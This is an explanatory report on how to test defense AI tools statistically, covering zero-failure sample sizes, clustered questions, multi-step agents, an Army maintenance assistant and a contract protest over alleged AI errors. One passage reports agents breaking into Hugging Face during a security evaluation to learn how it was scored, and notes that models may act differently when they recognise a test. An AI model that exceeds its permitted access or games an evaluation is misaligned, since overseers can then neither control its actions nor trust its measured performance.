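An assurance case for the repair assistant eventually needs a numerical claim about errors, for example that fewer than one answer in a hundred gives a wrong torque value. Testers have to estimate the error rate from a sample of answers, much as a pollster estimates support for a candidate. The sample size they need depends on how rare the errors have to be and on how much new information each extra answer adds.

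### What a clean run proves

If the assistant answers a share R of mechanics' questions correctly, the probability that it answers n randomly chosen questions without an error is Rⁿ. An assistant that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of answering 100 questions without an error, so 100 correct answers in a row are weak evidence that an assistant is more than 99% accurate. Its chance of answering 299 without an error is just under 5%.

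Testers can use this in reverse. They choose the reliability R they want to show and a confidence level C, then find the smallest n at which a tool no better than R would pass with a probability of at most 1 − C. Solving Rⁿ = 1 − C for n gives:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and testers round the result up. For 99% reliability at 95% confidence, the formula gives ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the assistant has to answer 299 questions without an error.

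| Reliability to show | Highest error rate | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 95% | 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If a tool makes no errors in n trials, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This means that a tool with a higher error rate would pass the test at most about 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular tool is good enough.

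The zero-failure test often rejects good tools. An assistant with an error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would fail the 299-question test 78% of the time. Testers can allow for this by planning a longer test, with 473 questions if they permit one error or 628 if they permit two. They have to choose the plan before they see the results, and they can't keep starting again after each failure. A tool with an error rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a single 299-question test, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, even with new questions each time.

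When the sample does contain errors, testers should report a range. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing every score with its standard error, a measure of how much the score would vary from one sample to another. For right-or-wrong answers, with p as the observed error rate, it is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% range is roughly the observed error rate, p, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the assistant gets 12 of 400 questions wrong, p is 3% and the range is 1.3% to 4.7%. This approximation works badly when errors are few, and an exact calculation gives 1.6% to 5.2%. With no errors, the approximation gives a range of 0% to 0%, which no finite test can justify, so that case needs the zero-failure formula.

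### Ten answers to one question

These formulas assume that every trial is independent, and asking one question 1,000 times breaks that assumption. If the assistant always finds the right page on brake pads but always misses the one on brake lines, a tester who asks only about pads will get 1,000 correct answers and never discover the failure.

Suppose testers write 100 questions and ask each one ten times. To find out what the 1,000 answers are worth, they can use the design effect, a correction from survey statistics:

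design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per question, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers to the same question. ρ is 0 when one answer to a question doesn't help to predict the next, and 1 when the assistant gets each question either always right or always wrong. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 answers are worth about 1,000 / 5.5 = 182 independent ones.

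| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent trials | Upper limit on the error rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 182 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% |

A team that ignored the correlation would report an error rate below 0.3% when its evidence supported only a rate below 1.6%. Testers can't estimate ρ from a run with no errors, because there are no errors to compare. They have to estimate it from an earlier trial with some failures or assume the worst case, ρ = 1.

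Rewordings of one question also form a cluster, as do different questions about the same page. Miller measured the effect of clustering on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The correct standard error was about three times the one that ignored the clusters, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. A depot that writes 20 questions on each of 30 pages of its manual may have the same problem.

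Repeating each question soon brings little further benefit. In an example by Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repetition can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from which questions happened to be in the sample.

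NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of a statistical guide called AI 800-3, also distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on a fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider set of questions that the list represents. The depot needs generalized accuracy, which has a wider margin of error. In NIST's data, some pairs of models might differ significantly on the list but not on the wider set.

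The guide also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and a test of logical arguments. They answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their results varied more between table questions. Repeating the table questions would therefore add less information than repeating the logic ones.

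Repeated runs are still useful for diagnosis because they show whether a failure happens every time or only sometimes. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the researchers behind the study of agent reliability by Rabanser and colleagues, recommends running every task several times. Its own tests of 14 models used five runs per task.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make results steadier unless users will have the same setting. At a temperature of zero, the model may always correctly answer a yes-or-no question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always miss one it used to get right 40% of the time. The answers stop varying, but the score depends more on which questions the testers picked.

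### Errors over many steps

An agent that reads a repair record, finds the part, checks the stock and places an order can fail at any step. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a job of k steps succeeds with probability pᵏ. At 95% per step, a 20-step job succeeds only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time, and a 90% success rate for the whole job requires about 99.5% per step.

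In practice, steps are seldom independent, because some jobs are harder than others, for example when records are incomplete. Suppose each step succeeds 99.9% of the time on half of the jobs and 90.1% on the other half. The average is still 95%, but the agent now completes 98% of the easy jobs and 12% of the hard ones, or about 55% overall. Depending on how failures are spread across jobs and steps, the same 95% average can produce any completion rate from 0% to 95%.

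An agent that checks its own work can recover from a mistake, so a failed step doesn't always make the whole job fail. But a wrong part number at step two can make every later step wrong, even if the agent carries those steps out correctly. A test that gives each step correct input would miss these errors.

The multiplication is therefore useful as a warning, but it doesn't predict reliability well. Testers should run whole jobs and count how many end correctly. The zero-failure formula then applies to jobs, so showing 99% reliability takes 299 complete jobs without a failure, however many steps each job has. Records of the individual steps help testers find where the failed jobs went wrong.

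### Building the test set

Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase (2025), in *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition*, distinguish published test sets from custom ones, which testers write for their own use. Published sets are cheap and let a buyer compare models, but few are very relevant to a particular truck. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also note that a buyer who takes a commercial model as it is may get only one acceptance test. That makes the choice of questions more important.

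The best source of test questions is real work. Before the assistant exists, the depot can collect questions that mechanics ask supervisors and help desks. Testers then draw from these at random. If they pick the questions themselves, they will tend to choose clear ones with clear answers, and the error rate will look lower than it is.

A random sample contains few rare cases. If 2% of questions concern brakes, a sample of 300 will have about six of them, too few to estimate the error rate for brake questions. Testers can sample brake questions separately and weight the results by how often each kind comes up. Suppose the assistant gets 6 of 300 brake questions wrong (2%) and 3 of 300 others (1%). Combining the samples without weighting gives an error rate of 1.5%. The weighted rate is 0.02 × 2% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1%. The depot should report both the weighted figure and the 2% for brakes,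 because a wrong answer about brakes can endanger a driver even when the average error rate is low.

Questions that the manual can't answer belong in the set too, and the correct response to them is to say so.

Reliable answer keys matter more as the target gets stricter. If 1% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect assistant will appear to make at least one error in 95% of 299-question tests. The Princeton University researchers found that grading errors in a customer-service test had distorted their measurements of how well agents could predict their own failures. After they removed the faulty items, scores improved for nearly all the agents. An expert should therefore check the key before the test and examine every apparent failure afterward. Checking only the failures would bias the result in the tool's favor, so the expert should also recheck a sample of the passes.

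Testers have to keep the questions from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the tool until it passes them. A question that has helped the developers find and fix a fault can go into the regression tests, but it no longer counts as new evidence of reliability. The Department of Defense manual on testing AI excludes generative models, but it has a sensible rule that the independent test set should grow over time and that planning documents should define how. The depot could add new real questions every quarter and retire those the developers have seen.

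### Weighing errors and setting a limit

In a simple error rate, an awkward sentence counts as much as a wrong brake torque. One remedy is to weight each kind of error by the harm it could do. In this invented example, two assistants each answer 1,000 questions.

| Kind of error | Weight | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward or confusing wording | 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong part, delaying a repair | 20 | 5 | 2 |
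| Wrong brake torque | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Total errors | | 45 | 13 |
| Total weighted harm | | 140 | 1,050 |

Assistant B makes far fewer errors than A but does more weighted harm. That result depends on a single answer. One serious error in 1,000 answers is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 0.56%, and A's lack of serious errors only puts its rate below about 0.3%, so the test hasn't shown that A is safer. The weights also depend on a judgment about how many delayed repairs are as bad as one faulty brake, and an official should make that judgment openly before the test.

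It is usually better to set a separate limit for each kind of error, so that a tool's good score on wording can't offset its mistakes about brakes. The Princeton University comment cites aircraft systems, which have to meet reliability targets that depend on the consequences of a failure. It also suggests a higher bar for full automation than for assistance, because an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to help a person but not to act alone.

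The depot can derive a limit by working backward from the harm it will accept. Suppose mechanics ask 2,000 brake questions a year, and an official will accept an average of one wrong torque a year reaching a truck. In a trial with planted errors, mechanics caught 90% of the wrong values. The highest acceptable error rate is then:

1 / (2,000 × 0.10) = 0.5%

Showing with 95% confidence that the tool's error rate is below a limit of 0.5% takes 598 trials with no errors. If mechanics caught only half of the wrong values, the limit would fall to 0.1% and the test would need 2,995 trials. Measuring how well people catch errors can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, although the catch rate also has a margin of error. The tool should pass only if the upper end of the confidence interval for its error rate is below the limit. One error in 250 questions gives an observed rate of 0.4%, but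 the true rate could easily be 2%.

### Comparing the tool with people

An error limit of 0.5% may be too strict if mechanics using the paper manual already get 2% of torque values wrong. Rejecting an assistant with a 1% error rate would then leave more faulty brakes on the road. But the same assistant would be worse than the manual if mechanics now get only 0.1% wrong. Many offices don't know their current error rate, because nobody has checked finished work systematically.

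To find out, the depot can give mechanics and the assistant the same test questions and have experts grade the answers without knowing whose they are. This shows who answers better, but the depot still needs to compare repairs done with and without the assistant. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this second comparison an uplift study and recommends that the Pentagon make such studies routine. NIST is also working on guidance, and the draft behind its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

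These comparisons need large samples when errors are rare. Suppose mechanics make mistakes on 2% of repairs without the assistant and 1% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the depot would need about 2,300 repairs in each group. Giving both groups the same tasks usually reduces the number, because neither group can get easier ones. A small depot could pool its results with other depots, or test mechanics on difficult repairs, where mistakes are more common, using training trucks.

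A person and a tool with the same error rate can pose different risks. A tired mechanic may misread one page, but an assistant with a fault in its search may give the same wrong torque at every depot that uses it. Such a fault may affect many trucks before somebody notices it, though it can then be easier to correct.

### What no sample can settle

The formulas apply only to questions like those in the sample. Suppose the assistant passes the 299-question test, and the depot then receives a new truck that accounts for 10% of questions. If the test included no questions about that truck, the assistant could be getting all of them wrong. The overall error rate could then be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. That is an extreme case, but no statistical method can estimate the error rate for the new truck without either new tests or a reason to believe that the trucks are alike.

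Leaked test items are another problem, because a model trained on the questions and answers can pass by reproducing them. A larger sample of leaked questions only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. In July 2026 NIST launched a program that tests models on unseen data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it will start with models that handle both images and text, so it won't soon help a depot evaluate its repair assistant.

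A model may also recognize a test and behave differently in it. OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a July 2026 security evaluation, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. A model looking up a torque value has less reason to treat a test as special, but an ordering agent might check its work more carefully if an order looks artificial. Testers can make this less likely by using real records and the same instructions and connections as in normal use. They should also grade a random sample of live work. If the live error rate is clearly higher than the test rate, the test was unrepresentative in some way, whether or not the model recognized it.

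### The department's own benchmarks

In February 2024 CDAO hired the data company Scale AI to work on several of these problems. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing* describes a one-year contract to develop a framework for testing language models. Department insiders would help write prompts and model responses, which would go through several layers of review. Scale would keep these "holdout" sets separate and use them to test existing models and new ones as they came out. It also planned model cards, short documents on what each model is suited for and how well it performs. Eventually, models would alert CDAO when their work fell outside what the tests had covered.

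Scale AI promised benchmarks tailored to the department's uses, such as organizing the findings of after-action reports, the reviews units write after exercises and operations. That task is close to the office work people now do on GenAI.mil.

Neither CDAO nor Scale appears to have published any scores or model cards from this work, or even the number of questions. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), from the group that studied generative AI for the department, came out ten months into the contract but doesn't mention the Scale benchmarks. It still lists "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the technology's problems. The task force recommended putting test teams into pilot projects. It closed that December, and CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* describes a successor that runs pilots in the areas the task force had identified.

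Scale has since worked with a different part of the government, NIST's AI center, to publish a benchmark that helps agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

CSIS criticizes CDAO's test guidance for lacking an active collection of benchmarks based on military work. In a simple search of a research archive, CSIS found that studies of language-model benchmarks rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2% concerned defense. Most of those dealt with cyberattacks and biological threats. CSIS has an interest in finding a gap because it is promoting its own set of defense benchmarks. Its search of public papers would also miss any tests the department has not published.

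The department has good reason to keep the questions secret, since publishing them would spoil the test. It could still publish the kinds of task, the number of independent questions, and each model's error rate with its range. An office could then see whether anyone had tested the models on work like its own.

Civilian guidance covers some of the same ground, although much of it is unfinished. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft voluntary guidance on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version by early December. In August it introduced a draft on assessing AI systems' real-world effects in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). A depot can already use Miller's formulas to test its repair assistant, but it will have to write the questions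 itself.

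## Maintenance: testing a tool that answers from technical manuals

The depot's repair assistant has a real counterpart in Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Maintenance (AIAM), a program that the Army's Communications-Electronics Command began developing in late 2024. The Army has described the tool's functions in some detail but doesn't appear to have published an error rate. Several studies of similar tools include figures that help to show where AIAM is likely to go wrong.

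### What soldiers ask AIAM

A soldier opens AIAM on a phone, tablet or laptop, identifies the equipment and describes the problem. Chmielewski and Murphy (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Maintenance tool undergoes successful unit testing*, report that the tool can find the relevant manual and suggest steps from a description as short as "screen broke". Soldiers can also ask how to operate equipment, or have AIAM list the items due for a routine inspection and fill in the inspection form.

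If AIAM can't solve the problem, it passes the request to a logistics assistance representative, a civilian expert who first tries to help remotely and then, if necessary, in person. The command planned these three tiers from the start. *CECOM ILSC transforms in contact to support the Army* (Abuhantash, Armstead and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with a generator that would not start. A planned feature for combat, called Battleshort, will let soldiers go straight to the expert.

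*Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the program had digitized 200 to 250 manuals by October 2026. That is roughly 3% of the planned total, which is about 7,500 according to 商傳媒's *美陸軍導入 AI 輔助維護系統 加速裝備修繕提升妥善率* (2026), a Taiwanese digest of foreign reports. The manual for one version of the Abrams tank fills seven volumes. Soldiers will still learn to use paper manuals, which regulations require as a backup.

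The first version hallucinated a lot. Colonel Cory Armstead, an official at the command, told Lawrence that the developers' approach was to take a publication and an AI model and "just jam them together". After several attempts they changed the design so that the model navigates the digitized manuals and pulls text from them directly. This should reduce invented steps, but it doesn't ensure that the model finds the right procedure.

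### What the Army has published about accuracy

Armstead said roughly 4,000 users had given feedback, and most had asked for more equipment or changes to the maintenance procedures. These requests help developers decide what to build next, but they are poor evidence of accuracy because soldiers can report only the errors they notice.

The best-described trial is a six-day acceptance test in 2025 with a support battalion of the 53rd Infantry Brigade Combat Team. Soldiers used AIAM on generators and two command-and-control systems. Chmielewski and Murphy report "overwhelmingly positive" feedback, and one member of the team said that AIAM got equipment back into service faster than traditional methods. But the article gives no repair times, number of questions or share of wrong answers. The developers also added 22 features between test days, so an error count would have combined results from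 several versions of the tool.

The Army article *CECOM ILSC AIAM team brings AI maintenance tool to Soldiers* (Chmielewski, 2026) makes the strongest claim, crediting human oversight with keeping the tool "100 percent accurate". The phrase is in a passage about loading new manuals, so it may refer only to whether the digital copies match the originals. In any case, no finite test could establish perfect accuracy. The article also says that AIAM's developers use a dashboard to find errors and omissions in the manuals, some of them decades old, which a tool would repeat even if it quoted the manuals perfectly.

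The dashboard is useful because paper manuals offer no easy way to collect thousands of mechanics' complaints about the same page. But the Army hasn't published hallucination rates from before and after the redesign, or a comparison with mechanics using paper. Either would help a maintenance officer judge the tool better than the number of users does.

### From question to repair

Errors can occur at several steps between the soldier's question and the finished repair. Testing each step separately shows the developers what to fix.

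| Link | Typical failure | Test that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the equipment and its configuration | The tool answers for a different variant | Ask the same question about vehicles that need different answers |
| Retrieve the right passage in the current revision | The search returns a neighboring page or an old edition | Use questions for which an expert has marked the correct page, including recently changed ones |
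| Extract values and warnings | The model takes a number from the wrong row or drops a warning | Compare every number, unit and warning with the page |
| Present them | A warning appears after the step it concerns | Watch mechanics follow the answer on a training vehicle |
| Have a supervisor vet the fix | The supervisor approves a plausible but wrong repair | Plant known errors and count how many get through |
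| Order the part | The order names a real part that doesn't fit this variant | Run complete jobs in a copy of the supply system and check the orders |

In the 2025 test, soldiers identified equipment by its national stock number, a standard supply code. At a demonstration in 2026 they took the information from the vehicle's data plate. This is safer than asking a model to guess the variant from a description, but a data plate may not show what a unit has changed since the vehicle left the factory. A test should therefore include modified vehicles. Ordinary code can do much of the matching, as it does in a Bosch factory tool that *SuSi-RAG* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes. The tool compares fault descriptions by similarity of meaning but requires component numbers to match exactly, since two nearly identical numbers can belong to different parts.

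The program has to convert a manual before anyone can search it. 商傳媒 reports that AIAM uses AI to turn the manuals' text into structured data, and that the developers have sharply reduced the human work this takes. If the conversion shifts a column in a torque table, every soldier who asks about that table will get a wrong value. Testers need to check the tool's answers against the original page, because checking them against the converted copy would miss the fault.

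Researchers have measured retrieval better than any other step. Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, built a tool for the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a common light aircraft. They had a language model write 400 questions with answers from the manual. Four maintenance experts, two of them certified technicians, reviewed the set and revised unrealistic questions. The tool searched images of the pages so that it could find diagrams as well as text.

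| Kind of question | Correct pages ranked first | Correct pages in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 78% | 100% |
| Cautions and safety notes | 78% | 95% |
| Procedures | 74% | 95% |
| Diagrams | 47% | 84% |
| All | 69% | 93% |

Results were worst for diagrams, probably because they contain little text to match. Real questions may also be harder than the test questions. One test question asked for the torque range for half-inch steel tubing with steel inserts, which gives a search many more specific terms to match than "screen broke" does.

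In the Cessna study, a retrieval error led to a dangerous instruction. Asked how to remove a radio antenna, the tool missed the page with the procedure and retrieved the next one, which had only a diagram. The model then invented a removal procedure from the drawing. It left out the real procedure's first step, which is to set the master switch to off. A reader would have had little reason to suspect the answer, because the steps were plausible and it cited real figures. Testers can look for this fault by removing the correct page and checking whether the tool reports that it can't answer.

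Ha and colleagues also report that the answers to 100 of the questions were 87% similar in meaning to the reference answers. This isn't an accuracy rate, since the tool's correct answer to the tubing question, 450 to 500 inch-pounds, also scored 87%, and an answer with one wrong digit might have scored nearly as high. For torque values, comparing the numbers directly would be a better test.

Finding the right document doesn't guarantee a good answer. On 26 maintenance questions, the Bosch tool ranked the right document first 25 times, compared with 16 for a more conventional search tool. With so few questions, the 95% range for the Bosch tool's success rate is 81% to 99%. An expert then graded the answers to 23 of the questions from 0 to 3. The Bosch tool earned 84% of the possible points and the conventional one 45%. Since the Bosch tool almost always retrieved the right document, some of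 the points it lost must be due to how the model used the documents.

### Real steps in the wrong place

Pulling text directly from a manual makes invented steps less likely, but the model can still choose a real step that doesn't apply. Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026) measured the two errors separately in *DiagFlowBench*. They turned 50 industrial troubleshooting flowcharts into 1,676 conversations. In half of the conversations, the operator at some point reported something the flowchart didn't cover, and the right response was to ask for clarification, redirect the operator or call for help. Ten models received an instruction not to force an answer and the complete flowchart, so a failed search could not have caused their mistakes.

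When the operator's report fit the flowchart, the models chose the correct next step 70% to 85% of the time. When the report didn't fit, they invented a step in 2% to 9% of cases and gave a real step that did not apply in 16% to 67%. The model that invented steps least often still misapplied real ones 43% of the time. Checking that each instruction appears in the manual would not catch any of these misapplied steps.

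Most of the ten models were small or old by late 2026, so current ones may do considerably better. The distinction still matters for AIAM, because Armstead's account of the redesign concerns fabricated responses. AIAM can refer questions it can't answer to an expert, but the Army hasn't published how often it does so when it should. Testers could find out by including faults that the manual doesn't cover and counting missed referrals. They should also count needless referrals, because a tool could avoid missing any by sending every question to an expert, which would make it useless.

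Testers need to check separately that the tool gives steps in the right order. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, without manuals, on 991 questions from Reddit about phones, computers and data recovery. GPT-5.4 did best, but all six made substantial errors, and models often recommended risky recovery steps before securing the owner's data. Those steps might have been reasonable at another point in the repair. The study didn't test the same models with manuals, so it can't show how much a design like AIAM's would help.

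A tool's accuracy can also differ a lot between types of equipment. In *CAMB* (2025), a benchmark for civil aviation maintenance, one open model scored 74% on a set of Airbus A320 questions and 48% on questions about the Hawker 800XP, a business jet. The best overall score was about 64%, though the models tested are now old. An average across AIAM's 200-odd manuals could hide similarly low accuracy on some equipment, so the Army should report results for each type and test the tool on each new manual before soldiers rely on its answers.

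### Which link is worth improving

Suppose AIAM identified the right configuration for 97% of questions, retrieved the right passage for 98% and extracted its contents faithfully for 99%. These are invented figures. If an answer needs all three and the errors are independent, the share of usable answers is:

0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 94.1%

About 59 answers in 1,000 would be unusable, even though no single link fails more than 3% of the time. If the errors were not independent, the unusable share could range from 3%, if they overlapped as much as possible, to 6%, if they never fell on the same question.

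Perfect identification of the configuration would raise the share of usable answers to 97.0%, compared with 96.0% for perfect retrieval and 95.1% for perfect extraction. A better language model might therefore help less than a barcode on each vehicle linked to an accurate record of its modifications. But with the Cessna study's 93% for retrieval, usable answers would fall to about 90%, and improving retrieval would help most. The harm each error could cause also matters, because a mechanic may quickly notice that a part doesn't fit but can't see that a torque value is wrong.

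Showing the original page beside the answer gives the mechanic a chance to notice an error, though it doesn't make the answer more accurate. It works best for extraction errors, because the correct number is on the page. It helps less when the page is for the wrong variant, because the page is genuine and the answer matches it. The example below assumes that mechanics notice 90% of extraction errors and half of the others; a depot would have to measure the actual rates. The table counts an answer with several errors only once, under the first link that failed.

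| Error | Per 1,000 questions | Unnoticed with the page shown |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong configuration | 30 | 15 |
| Wrong passage | 19 | 10 |
| Wrong value or missing warning | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 59 | 26 |

Most of the remaining danger comes from genuine pages that don't apply. The display should put the equipment variant and the manual's revision date next to the instruction so that a mechanic can compare them with the vehicle. Some mechanics won't look at the page, particularly after a long run of correct answers, and a genuine page may make others trust a wrong answer more. Testing mechanics on planted errors, with and without the page, would show whether the benefit of showing it is as large as the table suggests.

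The 94% also doesn't cover the last three links. Supervisors vet documented repairs in AIAM, but they also miss errors, and a supervisor who consults the same wrong page is likely to approve the wrong fix. Supply clerks then use AIAM's summaries of maintenance requests to order parts through the Global Combat Support System-Army, the service's logistics system. Ordinary code can check that a part number exists and fits the recorded variant, but the check is reliable only if the record is right, and the F-35's parts records in ALIS were often wrong.

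### Learning from answers in use

Once a tool is in daily use, its owners usually learn about errors from complaints. The Bosch tool answered 10,664 questions during eight months on a production line. Users flagged 529 answers, and experts confirmed that 400 of them were wrong, which is 3.75% of all answers. Nobody checked the 10,135 unflagged answers, so Zhang and colleagues call 96.25% an upper bound on accuracy. If 5% of the unflagged answers were also wrong, the true error rate would be about 8.5%.

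AIAM's user feedback has the same gap. The Army could close it by having experts grade a few hundred randomly chosen answers that drew no complaints. The gap matters more as the tool spreads. The Army opened the tool to the other services in early 2026, and *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Maintenance making strides in FY26* (Chmielewski, 2026) describes plans with Tobyhanna Army Depot to extend it to depot repairs, which tend to be more complex than those in a motor pool.

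### Predictive maintenance

AIAM's developers also want it to do predictive maintenance, which uses sensor readings and repair histories to estimate when a part will fail so that mechanics can replace it first. Predictive maintenance doesn't need a language model, and its forecasts are easier to test than written advice because testers can eventually compare them with what happened. If a program predicts which pumps will fail within 50 hours, testers can count the failures it missed and the healthy pumps it flagged. They can also measure whether vehicles spend less time out of service.

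Acting on a forecast complicates the test. Once a mechanic has replaced a pump, nobody knows whether the old one would have failed, so someone has to inspect the removed pumps or run some of them on a test bench. Otherwise, a program that raised needless alarms could appear to prevent many breakdowns.

Even so, the services have been slow to use predictive maintenance. Department policy had called for it for years, but GAO found in December 2022 that the services had made limited progress and did not consistently measure the results. *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more?* (Cohen, 2022) reports officials' estimates that existing projects had saved hundreds of millions of dollars, increased vehicle availability and cut working time. Without consistent measurement, it is hard to know how far to trust those estimates or which projects deserve more money.

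The Army's labor records would also be a poor way to check whether AIAM speeds up repairs, so testers would need to time the work themselves. The U.S. Army's *Dirty Data* compares a month of labor hours reported in the Army's logistics system with the times that technical manuals allow for each task. Most entries for direct labor were under an hour, even for jobs that should take several, probably because soldiers typed arbitrary values to satisfy a daily reporting requirement.

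AIAM could improve the records by logging repairs as they happen. Chmielewski (2026), in *CECOM ILSC brings its AI innovation to Soldiers and stakeholders*, reports that AIAM already uses its equipment histories to make predictions. But if AIAM misdiagnoses a fault and a supervisor approves the entry, the mistake enters the history used for later forecasts. The log should therefore record the tool's suggested diagnosis separately from what the mechanic found.

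## Procurement: bid evaluation, ordering and the record that must support a decision

An agency cannot judge a contract award by its outcome the way it can judge repair advice, because nobody finds out how the losing company would have done the work. But a losing bidder can ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or the Court of Federal Claims to review how the agency chose the winner. If a language-model tool helped evaluate the bids, the agency may have to explain, a year or more later, how the tool was used in the decision.

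### The White Sands contract

In May 2025 the Army invited bids for engineering support at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, under a contract that could last five and a half years. It received three bids, including one from TRAX International and one from Southwest Range Services, a joint venture that was already doing the work. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) describes how the Army rated these two bids.

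| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing | Outstanding (1 significant strength, 2 strengths) | Outstanding (2 significant strengths, 4 strengths) |
| Continuity of operations | Good (2 strengths, 1 weakness) | Outstanding (3 significant strengths) |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |
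| Evaluated cost | $420.0 million | $449.4 million |

The source selection authority, the official who picks the winner, decided that Southwest Range's technical advantages were worth an extra $29.4 million. The solicitation allowed this because it made the non-cost factors combined significantly more important than cost.

Evaluators mistakenly assigned TRAX its only weakness, on the grounds that it proposed to realign the existing staff by mirroring the range's own organizational structure. TRAX objected that its proposal mentioned "mirroring" only once, in a different section, and that nothing in the relevant section described such a plan. The Army conceded that it had "errantly assigned" the weakness but called this a "harmless error".

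GAO denied the protest on May 14, 2026. It agreed that the mistake had not hurt TRAX's chances, because the source selection authority didn't mention the weakness when explaining why Southwest Range's bid was better. The mistake also fell under the less important of the two technical headings. GAO's discussion of the weakness does not mention AI.

The AI allegations became public in late July, when TRAX sued in the Court of Federal Claims. According to Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?*, the complaint alleges that the Army used AI that hallucinated several times and made TRAX's bid look weaker than it was. The complaint calls the mistaken weakness a "classic AI hallucination" and says nobody on the evaluation board, which examined the bids for the source selection authority, had checked it. TRAX wants the court to order a new evaluation and award decision.

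Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* reports that the Army has said the source selection authority did not use AI to evaluate proposals. TRAX says that the Army "refused to say" whether the evaluation board used it. The Army declined to comment to Defense One on the lawsuit. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

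The error is established, but its cause is unknown. A tired evaluator could have confused two sections of a long proposal, or a retrieval tool could have found the word "mirroring" in one section and applied it to the criteria for another. The complaint refers to "made-up references", but TRAX itself argued to GAO that the word did appear in its proposal, which fits a misplaced passage at least as well as an invented one. A log of the board's use of AI, or a sworn statement that it used none, would probably settle the question.

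The answer could affect more than one weakness. TRAX argues that the source selection authority simply adopted the board's findings, and that the record doesn't show whether a person or a tool identified Southwest Range's strengths. If a tool invented those strengths, it would be hard to call the error harmless, because the award was based on them.

GAO's decision makes that less likely, at least for the three strengths it discusses at length. The first was Southwest Range's plan to keep all the current staff. TRAX pointed to a 97% figure in the proposal, but GAO found that it described the start of the previous contract in December 2019. The second was a streamlined management structure. The organization charts supported this, since Southwest Range's main departments reported directly to the program manager while several of TRAX's went through a deputy. The third was Southwest Range's plan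 for keeping the current staff working without interruption, which relied partly on digital systems already in use. TRAX objected that one of these was a government system that every bidder had to use. GAO found that the proposal described how Southwest Range would use its systems, and that the Army had given credit for this. TRAX could still argue, as its complaint does, that courts defer to officials' judgment and not to algorithms.

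The mistake was "harmless" only in the sense that GAO decided it probably didn't change the winner. Someone measuring a tool's accuracy would still count it as an error. Many losing bidders never protest, so the number of successful protests is a poor measure of how often evaluations contain mistakes.

### What an award has to withstand

GAO reviews whether the evaluation was reasonable and consistent with the solicitation and procurement law, but doesn't score the bids again. It will question conclusions that the agency failed to document. The protester must also show that it would have had a substantial chance of winning without the error.

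The Court of Federal Claims also needs enough explanation to review a decision. *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (Perry, 2026) describes a January 2026 case in which Eleit Technology challenged the award of an Army aviation and missile order. The court blocked the order, finding that the Army's technical evaluation did not explain enough for effective judicial review.

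Federal News Network reports that no federal acquisition rule specifically covers the use of AI in evaluating bids, so these general standards apply. Ira Rushing, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, told the outlet that agencies now have to prove that a person meaningfully reviewed the AI's output. That is one lawyer's reading, and the TRAX case may show whether the court agrees.

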